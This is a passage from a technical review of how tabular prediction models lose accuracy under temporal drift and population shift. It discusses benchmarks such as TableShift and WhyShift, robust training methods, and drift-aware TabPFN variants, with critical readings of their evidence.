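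Training lag could explain some of the changes, since the models trained once typically used no data from the last 637 days before the European test period. Monahan and da Silva removed this gap and found almost as much disagreement between the rankings, which rules it out as the main cause. But the models trained once still went without retraining for the two years of the test, while the others received new data every month, and this difference could be the main cause.

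Many of the changes were between models of nearly equal accuracy, so choosing the other model would often have made little difference to accuracy. A standard test showed a clear difference in accuracy at only 83 of the 425 European stations, and the rankings were more stable at those stations.

The number of candidate models also mattered. With nine models instead of three, the choice between training once and retraining monthly changed the European winner at 60.2% of stations, and shifting the retraining date by 15 days changed it at 22.8%. In an earlier version of the 15-day check, the shift also changed which dates the researchers scored, and the winner changed at 85.9% of stations. The tests scored forecasts from only one starting date per month over two years, so a different set of dates could easily favor a different model.

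### What to report

A report on a temporal test should first state how far ahead the model predicts and how often its owner will retrain it. It should also state the label delay and whether the training window expands or slides. Without these details, a lender that retrains once a year cannot tell whether a result from monthly retraining applies to its own model.

The number of test windows and the spread of scores across them matter as much as the average score. When comparing two models, the most useful figure is the spread of the difference between their scores, because a hard month usually lowers both. Suppose one model leads by an average of 0.010 in AUC over 12 months, and the monthly lead has a standard deviation of 0.020. The standard error of the average lead is then 0.020/√12 ≈ 0.006, so the lead is less than twice its standard error. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because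 the monthly models share most of their training data.

Monahan and da Silva also recommend repeating the test after small, uncontroversial changes, such as moving the retraining date by a week or two, and reporting how often the winner changes. The test dates have to stay the same in these repeats, or the result will mix the effect of the schedule with the effect of testing on different days.

Finally, a report should show how much accuracy the model loses as it ages. The tester can measure this by keeping each month's model and scoring it on later months as well. The AUCs in this example are invented:

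| Model | Tested on June | Tested on July | Tested on August |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use from June | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| In use from July | – | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| In use from August | – | – | 0.71 |

The June model's AUC falls by 0.07 between June and August, partly because August was a hard month in which even the newest model reached only 0.71. Comparing models within each column, as Ji and colleagues did with insurance claims, shows that AUC is about 0.01 lower for a model one month older and 0.03 lower for a model two months older. The company can weigh these losses against the cost of retraining.

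## What happens when the test data come from new places or populations?

Drift takes time to build up, but a model can also fail on its first day of use if the hospital, region or customer group is unlike those in its training data. Researchers check for this with external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a place whose data were not used to build it.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) mentions a model that estimates patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a US supplier of hospital software, offers the model, and hundreds of US hospitals have used it. When Wong and colleagues tested it independently, it performed "substantially worse" than the company had claimed. A hospital can't tell from scores measured elsewhere how well a model will work on its own patients, and it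 can't tell from a low score alone why the model fails. The hospital's patients may be harder to diagnose, its staff may record symptoms differently, or it may use another definition of sepsis.

### Holding out whole populations

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) introduced the first large set of such tests for tabular data. TableShift has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks drawn from public data on health, finance, education and politics. For each task, the researchers picked a column, such as region or insurance type, and held out the rows with certain values from training. They tested every model on unseen rows from the training populations (ID) and on rows from the held-out population (OOD). The table shows the shift gap of a tuned boosted-tree model on nine of the tasks.

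| The model predicts | Training population | Held-out population | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a student's next answer is correct | Some schools | Other schools | 34.5 |
| Whether a borrower repays a home-equity loan | Some levels of estimated credit risk | Other levels | 22.6 |
| Whether a low-income person has public health insurance | People without disabilities | People with disabilities | 14.5 |
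| Whether a child has high blood lead | Some household poverty levels | Other levels | 5.1 |
| Diabetes | White non-Hispanic people | Everyone else | 4.5 |
| High blood pressure after age 50 | People of low or normal weight | Overweight and obese people | 4.4 |
| Whether a person votes for president | Rest of the US | The South | 2.6 |
| Unemployment | People who finished high school | People who did not | 1.3 |
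| Income of at least $56,000 | Other US regions | New England | 1.3 |

The median drop across all 15 tasks was 5.1 points. This figure is little help in estimating how often models do worse on a new population, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which a well-tuned model had a statistically significant performance gap.

The four largest drops in accuracy occurred on the four tasks where the frequency of the label changed most. Across tasks and models, the size of the drop and the change in label frequency had a correlation of about 0.7. Part of this correlation follows from how accuracy is calculated. Suppose a model predicts that every borrower will repay. Its accuracy is 80% in a training population where 80% repay and 60% in a new population where 60% repay, although it is equally useless in both.

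In-distribution (ID) accuracy and the change in label frequency together accounted for about 99% of the variation in out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. A bank can't use this relation to predict its model's accuracy in a new region, because it would first need to know the region's default rate. The result is also based on only 15 tasks, since the change in label frequency is the same for every model tested on a given task.

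### Splitting a loss into its causes

Cai and colleagues proposed a way to divide a drop in a model's performance between changes in the inputs and changes in the relation between inputs and label. Their motivating example is a model that predicts whether people have a job. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was trained, but for only 61% in Maryland. Maryland may have more people whose employment is hard to predict, or similar people may be more or less likely to have a job there than in West Virginia.

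The method compares the two places on a mix of cases common to both. Let P be the old place and Q the new one, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's error rates there among cases with features x. The shared mix S gives weight to cases that are frequent in both places:

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

The increase in error then splits into three parts:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

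In the first and third parts, only the mix of cases changes. In the second, the mix stays fixed and only the relation changes. A hypothetical hospital model shows how this works:

| Patients | Share, old hospital | Share, new hospital | Shared mix | Error, old hospital | Error, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 80% | 40% | 64% | 10% | 15% |
| 65 and over | 20% | 60% | 36% | 20% | 30% |

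The overall error doubles from 12% at the old hospital to 24% at the new one. If both hospitals had the shared mix of patients, the error would be 13.6% at the old hospital and 20.4% at the new one, so the changed relation accounts for 6.8 of the 12 points. The shift to older patients accounts for the other 5.2 points, with 1.6 between the old hospital's mix and the shared mix and 3.6 between the shared mix and the new hospital's.

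Real tables have too many combinations of features to list like this. Cai and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict which place a row comes from, and they give more weight to rows whose origin is hard to predict. The method needs some labeled rows from the new place, but fewer than training a new model would.

The split helps the hospital choose a remedy. If the mix of cases is the cause, giving more weight to the right training rows may be enough. If the relation has changed, the hospital probably needs new labels or new features.

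### How often does the relation change?

Liu, Wang and colleagues used this method in WhyShift, another benchmark from 2023, which they describe in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Its data come from the US census, traffic accidents and taxi rides, and most of its tests move a model from one state or city to another. Among the pairs of places where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, changes in p(y|x) caused over half of the loss in 87.2% of cases, though the paper's introduction puts the share at 80%. These changes were the main problem by either figure, but the exact share is uncertain. The paper also gives 169 both as the number of pairs with such a loss and as the number of all pairs in its main settings.

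The findings from TableShift and from Cai and colleagues can both be right, even though TableShift's gaps followed label frequency and had no clear link with the researchers' measure of concept shift. As the loan example at the start showed, a change in the overall default rate usually changes the rate within each income group too, and Cai and colleagues' method counts that as a change in the relation between income and default.

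Liu and colleagues suspect that the relation between inputs and labels changes so often in tables because tables leave out important facts. A census row, for example, contains only a few of the things that determine a person's income, whereas a photograph of a cat contains nearly everything needed to label it, wherever someone took it.

Their best example is a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000. When they moved it from California to Puerto Rico, it lost about 10 points of accuracy, and a changed relation between the inputs and income accounted for 89% of that loss. The errors were concentrated among educated people in fields where communication matters, such as management, law and teaching. The researchers guessed that the model lacked information about language, so they added a census question about how well people speak English. The loss shrank to about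 2 points. The apparent concept shift was therefore largely covariate shift in a variable missing from the original data. Adding the same variable made no significant difference to a model moved from California to South Dakota.

The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. It again found that changes in p(y|x) were the most common kind of shift.

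### The case for i.i.d. benchmarks

A test on randomly held-out data may overestimate a model's accuracy at a new hospital or in a new region, but it can still be used to choose the best model if all the models lose accuracy in a consistent way.

There is good evidence for such regularity. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many image models and found that OOD accuracy closely followed ID accuracy:

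OOD accuracy ≈ a × ID accuracy + b, with a > 0

If every model lies exactly on this line, both tests rank the models in the same order, however large the loss. The pattern held across different network designs, settings, training times and amounts of training data, and it appeared in photographs, satellite images and pictures of wildlife. It was weaker on some artificially corrupted images and on tissue images from different hospitals.

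TableShift extended the finding to tabular data, with a correlation of 0.81 between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. No method consistently beat XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost on the held-out populations, so picking one of these for its good record on random tests would have been a good choice. Tree ensembles were also competitive at the new place in six of the seven settings in WhyShift. Random tests are also easier to run and can use every row, while a benchmark with one held-out region measures only how models do in that region.

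The figure of 0.81 is weaker support than it seems, however, because it pools all tasks and models. Suppose two models take two tasks:

| | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, model A | 90 | 85 |
| Easy task, model B | 88 | 87 |
| Hard task, model A | 70 | 62 |
| Hard task, model B | 68 | 64 |

The correlation between ID and OOD scores over the four rows is 0.98, yet on both tasks the model with the higher ID score has the lower OOD score. The pooled correlation is high only because scores on the easier task are higher in both tests. Using accuracy makes this problem worse, since any task with a very common label produces high scores in both tests. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which looks for the same pattern in tabular data, therefore also compares macro-F1 scores, which give rare labels the same weight as common ones.

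Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by looking at each pair of places separately. They trained 22 methods with 200 settings each and measured how well a straight line fits the relationship between the models' ID and OOD accuracy. An R² of 1 means that all models lie on the line, and 0 means that the line does not help predict OOD accuracy from ID accuracy.

| From → to | The model predicts | Accuracy lost by XGBoost (points) | Share due to changed relation | R² |
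|---|---|---|---|---|
| California → Puerto Rico | High income | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | Moving home | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| New York City → Bogotá | Taxi ride over 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Nebraska → Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| California → Oregon | Severe accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| New York State, 2010 → 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
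| Younger → older Californians | High income | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The line fits well in the last two rows, where the inputs account for most of the loss, and badly elsewhere. But those are the only two rows that represent input shifts, and the researchers created one of them by resampling people by age. The fit also doesn't consistently get worse as the relation changes more, since the taxi data have the largest share of relation change but a better fit than the accident data.

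These results suggest that the choice of benchmark tasks can produce the line. Liu and colleagues looked at five datasets that researchers often use to test models on a new demographic group, for example by training on white men and testing on non-white women. They compared the old model's error on the new group with the lowest error that a model trained on that group could reach:

relative regret = error of the old model / lowest achievable error − 1

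If an old model has an error of 15% where a new one could reach 12%, its regret is 25%, because its error is a quarter higher. Regret was small in the five popular datasets, so the old relation still held for the new group. It was often much larger in the seven settings that Liu and colleagues picked to cover a wide range of relation changes. They also had reason to pick difficult cases, so neither set shows what is typical.

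ID and OOD accuracy can even be negatively correlated. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that mislabeled training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. Roughly, a flexible model fits the wrong labels by giving weight to the irrelevant features. This does little harm while those features behave as they did in training, but it causes errors when they change.

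Features that are only accidentally linked to the label cause similar problems. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that estimate a model's OOD performance without new labels. The methods failed on image and text collections in which the label was strongly linked to an irrelevant attribute. They ranked models fairly well on a collection whose split avoided such links, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

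The model that scores best on an i.i.d. test is therefore a reasonable first choice when the new population differs mainly in its mix of cases. It is a less reliable choice when the data omit important variables, and a hospital or lender rarely knows in advance that they do. Evaluators can still use a random test split to select a few good models, then choose among them by their performance on held-out groups.

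### Foundation models on unseen groups

Tuned traditional models beat the foundation models on BeyondArena's 18 grouped datasets. This gap remained statistically significant after *Beyond IID* accounted for table size, but the foundation models' disadvantage on temporal data did not.

One possible reason is that many foundation models learn from synthetic tables whose test rows come from the same source as their training rows, so they are rarely trained to predict for a customer or hospital that is not in the training rows. Prior Labs added grouped synthetic tables to the training of TabPFN-3.5, which would address this.

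How the data are prepared also affects the results. In some grouped tasks, each row has its own label, and the model must predict for a new source, such as another country. The benchmark removes the column that identifies the group from these tasks so that models can't memorize it. Keeping the column changed the ranking considerably (Kendall's tau 0.43) and improved TabPFN-2.6 substantially, so the main results understate that model's performance. In other tasks, all rows of a group share one label, such as whether a customer is a fraudster, and the benchmark replaces the identifier with a summary of the group's rows. Skipping this step changed the ranking less (tau 0.81).

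The type of split can also affect model rankings. Random splits distorted them on the two grouped datasets described earlier (taus of 0.49 and 0.60), but two datasets are too few to tell how often this happens.

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine foundation models on three TableShift tasks: home-equity loans, blood lead and voting. Two of the models needed too much memory to run on the voting data. They reported that AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 on new populations and concluded that every model gets worse. But they also reported that in some cases a model did slightly better on the new population.

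The loan results are especially uncertain because the ID test set has only 278 rows. Even if half of those borrowers repaid, an AUC of 0.72 would have a standard error of about 0.03, as large as many of the gaps. Repeating each test with five random seeds doesn't reduce this error, because every run uses the same 278 borrowers. All the models are also tested on those borrowers, so a sample that happened to be easy to predict would give every model a gap.

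Two of the study's conclusions don't hold up. The study compares models pretrained on real tables with models pretrained on synthetic ones, and puts TabPFN and Google's TabFM in the first group. But it also describes TabFM as trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets, and other papers describe TabPFN as pretrained on synthetic data. The comparison therefore can't show whether pretraining on real data makes a model more robust.

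The study also describes label shift as the most harmful kind, associates it with the loan task, and reports that this agrees with TableShift. But in its own results, the gap was largest for blood lead, whereas in TableShift the loan task lost 22.6 points of accuracy and the blood-lead task lost 5.1. The different measures may explain the reversal, since pure label shift leaves AUC unchanged, as in the earlier loan example, but can change accuracy a great deal.

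Loza and colleagues also report that models with better in-distribution (ID) scores tended to have better out-of-distribution (OOD) scores, as TableShift had found for older models. On the loan data, however, TabICL and TabICLv2 had the best OOD scores but only moderate ID scores. The small ID sample could explain this too.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimization, makes the average error on the training data as small as possible, so a group with few examples has little influence. Robust training methods are designed to prepare a model for other populations using only the data already available.

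Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of whichever group the model serves worst. If L_g is the average loss on group g and π_g is that group's share of the training data, the two methods solve:

ordinary training: minimize Σ π_g L_g

group DRO: minimize max over g of L_g

Suppose 90% of a lender's customers live in cities and 10% in the country. One model has an error of 5% in cities and 40% in the country, and another has 12% and 20%. Ordinary training would choose the first because its average error is 8.5%, against 12.8% for the second, while group DRO would choose the second because its error on the worse-served group is lower. If the lender expands until half its customers are rural, the second model will have an average error of 16% and the first 22.5%. If the mix never changes, choosing the second model will have added 4.3 percentage points to the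 average error.

The second model's error cannot exceed 20% for any mix of these two groups, as long as the error within each group stays the same. This guarantee doesn't cover a third group, or rural customers who behave differently in another country. Other versions of DRO don't need groups and guard against every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data.

Domain generalization methods look for patterns that hold in all the training domains, in the hope that they will also hold in new ones. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) seeks a representation for which the same classifier is best in every training domain. Domain-adversarial training tries to remove information about which domain a row came from. Both methods need at least two training domains, which only 10 of the 15 TableShift tasks provide.

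In TableShift, these methods tended to shrink the shift gap, but mainly by lowering ID accuracy. A model that goes from 90% ID and 80% OOD to 82% and 80% has a gap of 2 points instead of 10, but its OOD accuracy is unchanged. In WhyShift, DRO's results depended heavily on its settings and varied from one pair of places to the next. On Wild-Tab, a benchmark with three large regression datasets, Helli and colleagues found that none of the ten domain-generalization methods consistently beat ordinary training of an MLP. Boosted trees had no advantage there either.

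Results on images were similarly disappointing. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the DomainBed benchmark showed that earlier gains had come largely from inconsistent testing. Some newer methods do better. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists an accuracy of 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for IRM and up to 87.3% for recent methods. Some of the best methods use a different kind of network, which may account for part of their lead.

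Robust methods may have performed poorly on tabular data for at least two reasons. First, each method protects against a particular set of shifts, which may not include the one that occurs. The income model, for example, could not have learned about language in Puerto Rico from reweighted Californian data. Second, researchers usually choose a method's settings using ID validation data, which favors settings that perform well on average in the old population. When Liu and colleagues used data from the new place instead, DRO improved notably, but so did tree ensembles.

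The underlying model also matters. In both benchmarks, DRO was used to train an MLP, while the strongest competitors were boosted trees. Wang and colleagues found that the type of model and its settings affected performance more than the set of shifts that DRO guarded against. Gardner and colleagues' first attempt to combine robust training with more advanced networks did not change the overall result.

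Robust training can still outperform ordinary training when a misleading pattern reverses. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimization (IRM) on texts in which a cue about an actor usually appears with one label.

| Accuracy | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Cue absent | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Cue points to the right label | 0.87 | 0.73 |
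| Cue points to the wrong label | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Ordinary training scores higher than robust training when the three conditions are weighted equally (0.73 to 0.70), but these averages hide how much more ordinary training depends on the cue. The average loss in a benchmark can therefore make robust training look pointless even if it prevents the worst failures.

### Adapting TabPFN to rare groups

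In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (October 2026) studied subpopulation shift, in which the groups stay the same but their proportions change. In their simulation, two common groups made up 90% of the training data and two rare groups made up the rest, but all four were equally common in the test data. TabPFN-3's accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was only about 31% in the worst group.

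TabPFN predicts by giving each training row a weight, called attention, and adding up the weights of the rows with each label. For a new row from a common group, a median of 97% of the weight went to training rows from the same group, compared with only 23% for a row from a rare group. Predictions for rare groups therefore depended mostly on data from people in other groups.

The adaptation changes how the model assigns these weights. TabPFN describes a new row by a list of numbers u and training row i by a list kᵢ. A small network s multiplies each number in u by a factor before the model compares the two:

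weight of row i ∝ exp(kᵢ · [u × s(u)])

Kim and colleagues retrained only this network, which contains 0.016% of the model's parameters. They used group DRO, with clusters of similar training rows within each label as the groups, so they did not need to know the real groups. In the simulation, the median weight on a rare row's own group rose from 23% to 56%.

A second version, called multi-source, makes predictions from several subsets of the training data and prepares the model for the worst mixture of those predictions. The table shows the average accuracy over groups ("mean") and the accuracy in the worst group ("worst"), in percent, for five common benchmark datasets and for census income data from three states.

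| Model | Five benchmarks: mean / worst | Income, same state: mean / worst | Income, new state: mean / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 72.9 / 46.0 | 79.1 / 66.1 | 78.2 / 64.3 |
| TabPFN-3 | 73.8 / 47.9 | 79.6 / 66.8 | 78.2 / 64.2 |
| TabPFN-3, ordinary fine-tuning | 73.9 / 48.0 | 79.8 / 67.5 | 78.1 / 64.3 |
| TabPFN-3, group DRO | 79.3 / 72.6 | 79.2 / 71.1 | 78.5 / 68.3 |
| TabPFN-3, multi-source | 79.1 / 69.3 | 80.0 / 71.2 | 79.2 / 71.9 |

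Worst-group accuracy rose by almost 25 points on the five benchmarks, and mean accuracy also rose. Ordinary fine-tuning barely helped, so the gain came from the robust objective. The group DRO version also raised average worst-group accuracy for four other foundation models, including TabPFN-3.5, which went from 49.3% to 71.5% on the five benchmarks. On TabPFN-3, the whole procedure took about 24 seconds per result, compared with 5 seconds for the unadapted model.

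Kim and colleagues' two measures give the rare label as much weight as the common one, because their groups combine a personal attribute with the label, for example women who default and women who repay. A model can therefore improve on both measures while making more mistakes overall. Suppose 10 of 100 shoppers buy something. A model that correctly classifies 4 of the 10 buyers and 88 of the 90 others has an accuracy of 92%, but its average over the two groups is only 69%. Another model correctly classifies 8 buyers and 76 others, which lowers accuracy to 84% and raises the group average to 82%. A shop could get some of the same effect with the first model by lowering the probability at which it counts someone as a buyer.

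The gains were also uneven. For income in Massachusetts, plain TabPFN already had a worst-group accuracy of 77.0%, which group DRO reduced to 70.9% and the multi-source version to 72.8%. Both versions learn only from the old population, which can prepare a model for a new mix of familiar groups but contains no examples of a relation that exists only in the new place.

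## Can a model be prepared in advance for drift?

Robust training across groups ignores the order of the rows, but in dated data that order can reveal a trend. If defaults among low-income borrowers rose in each of the last three years, a model could predict another rise. Several methods try to use such trends without training on any rows from the future period, even unlabeled ones. When they predict the label of a new case, their only information about the new period is the case's date.

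### Giving the model the date

Practitioners often delete the date before training because they regard it as noise. Cai and Ye examined what this does to an MLP trained on Homesite Insurance, one of TabReD's eight datasets. The raw data showed weekly and yearly cycles and a trend, but the network's internal representation of the rows differed only between weekdays and weekends. They concluded that networks lose useful information about time and designed an encoding of the date to restore it.

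The encoding describes each date by its position in several cycles. For a cycle of length T, it computes

Fourier(t, T) = [sin(2πkt/T), cos(2πkt/T)] for k = 1, 2, …, K

For the weekly cycle, with t counted in days from a Monday and k = 1, every Tuesday gets the values 0.78 and 0.62, whether it falls in the training period or two years later. Larger values of k add faster waves, which let the network fit sharper patterns such as a jump at the weekend. Cai and Ye computed these values for cycles of a year, a month, a week and a day, and passed them through a small trainable layer. They also added an optional trend term, the date rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

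They compared this encoding with simpler ones on TabReD. The table shows the average change in performance relative to the same model without a date.

| Form of the date | Plain MLP | MLP with numerical embeddings | ModernNCA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | −0.04% | −0.06% | −0.04% | −0.05% |
| Year, month, day, hour, minute, second | −0.70% | −0.15% | −0.32% | −0.39% |
| General-purpose numerical embedding | +0.70% | +0.01% | +0.02% | +0.25% |
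| Cycles and trend | +1.31% | +0.01% | +0.30% | +0.54% |

The raw date probably fails because every test date is larger than every training date. A network trained on days 1 to 365 has no examples from day 380, so it extrapolates whatever slope it fitted to the date. Splitting the date into parts leaves the same problem with the year and also puts December (12) as far as possible from January (1). The cyclical encoding avoids both problems, as long as the training data cover the whole cycle. With only nine months of training data, the test months fall in a part of the yearly cycle that the data don't include. The trend term has the same weakness as the raw date.

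Most of the 1.31% gain comes from a single dataset. A later paper by the same two researchers, *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, lists scores for a plain MLP with and without the encoding, and the average gain is almost the same. The error on Sberbank Housing's property prices fell by 8%, while the average gain on the other seven datasets was about 0.35%. Even the housing result is uncertain, since the error fell from 0.264 to 0.243 and the standard deviation between training runs was 0.015 with the encoding.

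After Cai and Ye added the encoding, the days of the week became clearly distinct in the network's internal representation. This is weak evidence that the network needed the information, because using the date as an input will make the representation differ between dates whether or not it improves the predictions.

### Adjusting each feature over time

A salary of $55,000 may be high one year and below average a few years later. A model that learned "people with high incomes repay" as a fixed dollar threshold will then misjudge people, even if the underlying rule still holds. *Feature-aware Modulation*, published in December 2025, tries to correct the features before the model uses them. It replaces each feature x by

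x̃ = γ(t) × YJ(x; λ(t)) + β(t)

Here γ rescales the feature, β shifts it, and λ changes the shape of its distribution. YJ is the Yeo-Johnson transformation, a standard way to make skewed data more symmetric. For x ≥ 0 and λ ≠ 0 it is

YJ(x; λ) = [(x + 1)^λ − 1] / λ

and a mirror-image formula handles negative values. With λ = 1, the feature keeps its shape. With λ = 0.5, the values 3, 8 and 15 become 2, 4 and 6, so the long upper tail shrinks.

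Suppose salaries average $40,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000 in year 1, and $60,000 with a standard deviation of $15,000 in year 5. With salaries in thousands of dollars and λ = 1, the right adjustment is γ = 1/10 in year 1 and γ = 1/15 in year 5, with β = −4 in both years.

| Salary | Adjusted value, year 1 | Adjusted value, year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| $55,000 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
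| $75,000 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

A rule that approves everyone with an adjusted value of at least 1 now works in both years. Nobody has to supply the average salaries, because a small network learns the adjustment from the date. It takes the encoded date as input, outputs γ, β and λ for every feature, and trains together with the main model to make the predictions more accurate. A feature whose meaning doesn't change, such as the number of people in a household, can keep the same values over time.

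In the formula, however, the adjustment depends only on the date, so the network has to extrapolate to year 6. If it continues the trend, it uses an average of $65,000 and a standard deviation of $16,250. If inflation has stopped and the true figures are the same as in year 5, an applicant with $75,000 gets an adjusted value of 0.6 instead of 1.0, and the lender wrongly turns that person down.

On TabReD, the paper compared 20 combinations of model and method. The table shows the average ranks of some of them.

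| Model | Without the date | With the date encoding | With modulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MLP | 16.00 | 14.38 | 11.00 |
| MLP with numerical embeddings | 10.88 | 11.25 | 10.00 |
| TabM | 7.25 | 5.13 | 3.50 |
| XGBoost | 6.38 | – | – |
| CatBoost | 4.38 | – | – |

TabM with modulation ranked first overall, ahead of CatBoost, and the paper presents this as the first time a deep tabular method has consistently beaten boosted trees under temporal shift. The individual scores don't support "consistently". TabM scored better on five datasets and CatBoost on two, and they tied on one. On three of TabM's five, its lead was smaller than the standard deviation across its training runs, which leaves each model with two clear wins. TabM also had an encoding of the date that the trees lacked.

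Adjusting only the input features improved the plain MLP by an average of 1.83%, most of the 2.09% gained by adjusting the inputs, the inner layers and the output together. Adjusting the inputs and the output gained only 1.54%, less than adjusting the inputs alone, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a percent are mostly noise. For models with numerical embeddings, the paper adjusts only the raw inputs, because the embeddings turn each number into waves whose scale and skewness no longer correspond to anything like "high income".

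Sberbank Housing again accounts for about two thirds of the MLP's 2.09% average improvement, because the MLP's error on that dataset fell by 11%. This fits the motivation for the method, since modulation should correct for rising prices. A user whose features don't inflate should expect a much smaller improvement. The average on the other seven datasets was 0.8%.

Percentage gains from different papers are not comparable, because the baselines differ. On Home Credit Default, the plain MLP in *Feature-aware Modulation* has an AUC of only 0.55, whereas Rubachev and colleagues' plain MLP reached about 0.85. A linear model gets 0.82 in *Feature-aware Modulation*, so the paper's MLP was evidently not working properly on this data. Modulation hardly helped, but a method that fixed the problem would seem to improve the MLP by 50%, even if the method had nothing to do with time.

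### Pretraining on tables that drift

An encoded date helps a model only if its own training table contains enough history to show how the data change. Helli and colleagues tried to make up for missing history by training their model, Drift-Resilient TabPFN, on millions of synthetic tables in which the relations between columns change over time. During this training, the model has to predict the later rows of each table from the earlier ones.

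Each synthetic table comes from a structural causal model, a network of variables in which each variable is a function of its causes plus random noise:

v = h(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, ε)

The variables v₁, v₂ and so on are the causes, the weights w set their strength, h is a randomly chosen function, and ε is noise. To make a table, the generator draws a random network, picks some of its variables as features and another as the label, and runs the network once for each row. In ordinary TabPFN's training data, the weights stay the same for the whole table. Helli and colleagues let a few of them change with time, using a second random causal model that takes the time period as input and outputs the change in each selected weight.

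For example, a synthetic table might define default risk as debt minus w times income. A second model sets w to 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 in the first three periods and 0.4 in the fourth. Drift-Resilient TabPFN receives the labeled rows from the first three periods and must predict the labels in the fourth. A model that pools the old rows will act as if w were about 0.8. To do well on many such tables, Drift-Resilient TabPFN has to infer from the rows which relationships are changing and in which direction.

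The kind of shift depends on which link changes. Changing a link among the causes of the features produces covariate shift, while changing the link from income to default produces concept shift. A single second model can also change several weights at once, so the changes are often correlated, as they might be when a recession affects income and debt together. Helli and colleagues acknowledge that real changes may not follow such a process. They changed only a few links per table because causal research suggests that real mechanisms often change a few at a time.

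Pretraining used about 31 million synthetic tables but has to be done only once. On a new table, the model needs no tuning and took an average of 10.9 seconds to train and predict. Like the original TabPFN, it works only on small tables, so Helli and colleagues had to shrink some of their real datasets.

### A large gain on synthetic data

Helli and colleagues report that Drift-Resilient TabPFN reached an OOD AUC of 0.832 on 18 test datasets, compared with 0.786 for the strongest competitor. The results differ greatly between the eight synthetic datasets and the ten real ones.

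| OOD AUC | Eight synthetic datasets | Ten real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.844 | 0.822 |
| Best other result | 0.749 | 0.820 |
| CatBoost with the date | 0.730 | 0.796 |
| CatBoost without the date | 0.613 | 0.794 |
| CatBoost, latest period only | 0.684 | 0.752 |

Nearly all of the average gain comes from the synthetic datasets. On real data, the improvement was 0.002, much smaller than the 0.010 margin of error, and ordinary TabPFN did about as well.

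CatBoost's results suggest why. On synthetic data, adding the date raised its AUC by 0.117, and even training on only the latest period worked better than pooling all periods without dates. The synthetic tables therefore drift strongly and in a way that depends on the date. On real data, adding the date raised AUC by only 0.002, and discarding the older rows hurt performance considerably. Either the real data had little temporal pattern to exploit, or the pattern was too irregular to learn from so few periods.

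Other measures on the real datasets are more favorable. Accuracy rose from 0.712 to 0.736, and expected calibration error fell from 0.083 to 0.062. Drift pretraining therefore seems to have improved the predicted probabilities without improving the ranking much. Helli and colleagues observed on a synthetic example that the model becomes less certain as the test period gets further from the training data.

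On data from the training period, the model's AUC on the real datasets was slightly lower than ordinary TabPFN's (0.887 against 0.894).

On the Brazilian kidney registry described earlier, Drift-Resilient TabPFN had a much larger advantage in identifying deaths, though some of that advantage may come from being given the year of each record. It was worse calibrated there than standard TabPFN, whereas Helli and colleagues found it was better calibrated.

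### Two later tests

Shah and Burghardt (2026), in *NOMADD*, re-ran Drift-Resilient TabPFN to compare it with their own method. On 15 real datasets, its average AUC was 0.802, against 0.800 for ordinary TabPFN with the date as a feature. Helli and colleagues had found the same 0.002 gain. The two results aren't fully independent, because the 15 datasets come from Helli and colleagues' benchmark code. The original test set had only ten real datasets, so at least five of the 15 weren't in it. If those are datasets on which Helli and colleagues tuned their model, they would favor Drift-Resilient TabPFN and make the small gain even less impressive.

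The other test looks much worse for the method. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, November 2026) compared Drift-Resilient and standard TabPFN on 14 datasets, one of them in two versions, to test whether adapting a model in advance removes the need to monitor it for harmful shifts. Drift-Resilient TabPFN's OOD accuracy was 1.4 points lower on average, and 2.2 points lower on the shifts that had clearly hurt standard TabPFN, all of which were still harmful to the drift-resilient version.

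This is weak evidence about drift over time, because nearly all of the shifts are of other kinds. The researchers trained models on one hospital and tested them on another, trained on men and tested on women, or trained on photographs and tested on sketches. Half of the datasets are images or texts that another network had turned into columns of numbers.

| Type of data | Results | Average change in OOD accuracy |
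|---|---|---|
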